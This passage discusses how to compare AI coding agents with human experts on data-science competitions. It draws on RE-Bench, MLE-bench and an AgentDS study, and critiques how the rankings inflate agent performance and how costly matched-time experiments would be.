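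RE-Bench suggests that how an agent compares with people depends on how long both have to work, so no single medal rate can describe it. If that holds on Kaggle problems, an agent that rarely wins a medal against months of human work could still beat most experts when both have only an afternoon. MLE-bench can't test this because Kaggle doesn't record how long people worked.

*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence, although people and agents had the same problems but not the same amount of time. The researchers wrote 17 new data-science problems and held a ten-day competition in which 29 teams submitted solutions, using any AI tools they liked. Afterwards, the researchers gave three coding agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, ten minutes per problem, or under three hours in total.

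The agents would have placed 9th, 10th and 11th. Kaggle gives bronze to the top 40% of a field this small, which here means the top 11 places, so all three would have won a medal. GPT-5.5 would also have won one, as it ranked 11th after writing one script per problem from a single prompt.

These ranks make the agents look stronger than they were, because a team scored zero on every problem it skipped. Many teams evidently skipped much of the competition, while the agents attempted every problem. The median team's overall score was 0.156, on a scale where 1 means first place on every problem. The best team scored 0.860. The best agent scored 0.510, about what an entrant would get by finishing in the middle of those who submitted to each problem.

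Luo and colleagues conclude that people working with AI outperform either alone. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it included no group of people working without AI and gave the agents very little time. They also designed the problems so that standard methods would do badly, which makes the results a poor guide to ordinary Kaggle competitions.

A fully matched version of MLE-bench would take a lot of expert time. RE-Bench used 568 hours of expert work for seven tasks, with about ten attempts per task. Having ten people work for 24 hours on each of MLE-bench's 75 competitions would take 18,000 hours, and the top-10% cut-off in each competition would still depend on a single person's score. A matched experiment could compare an agent with a typical expert given the same time, but measuring the medal standard that OpenAI used would require far more people. Contamination would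 also remain if the experiment reused the old competitions.
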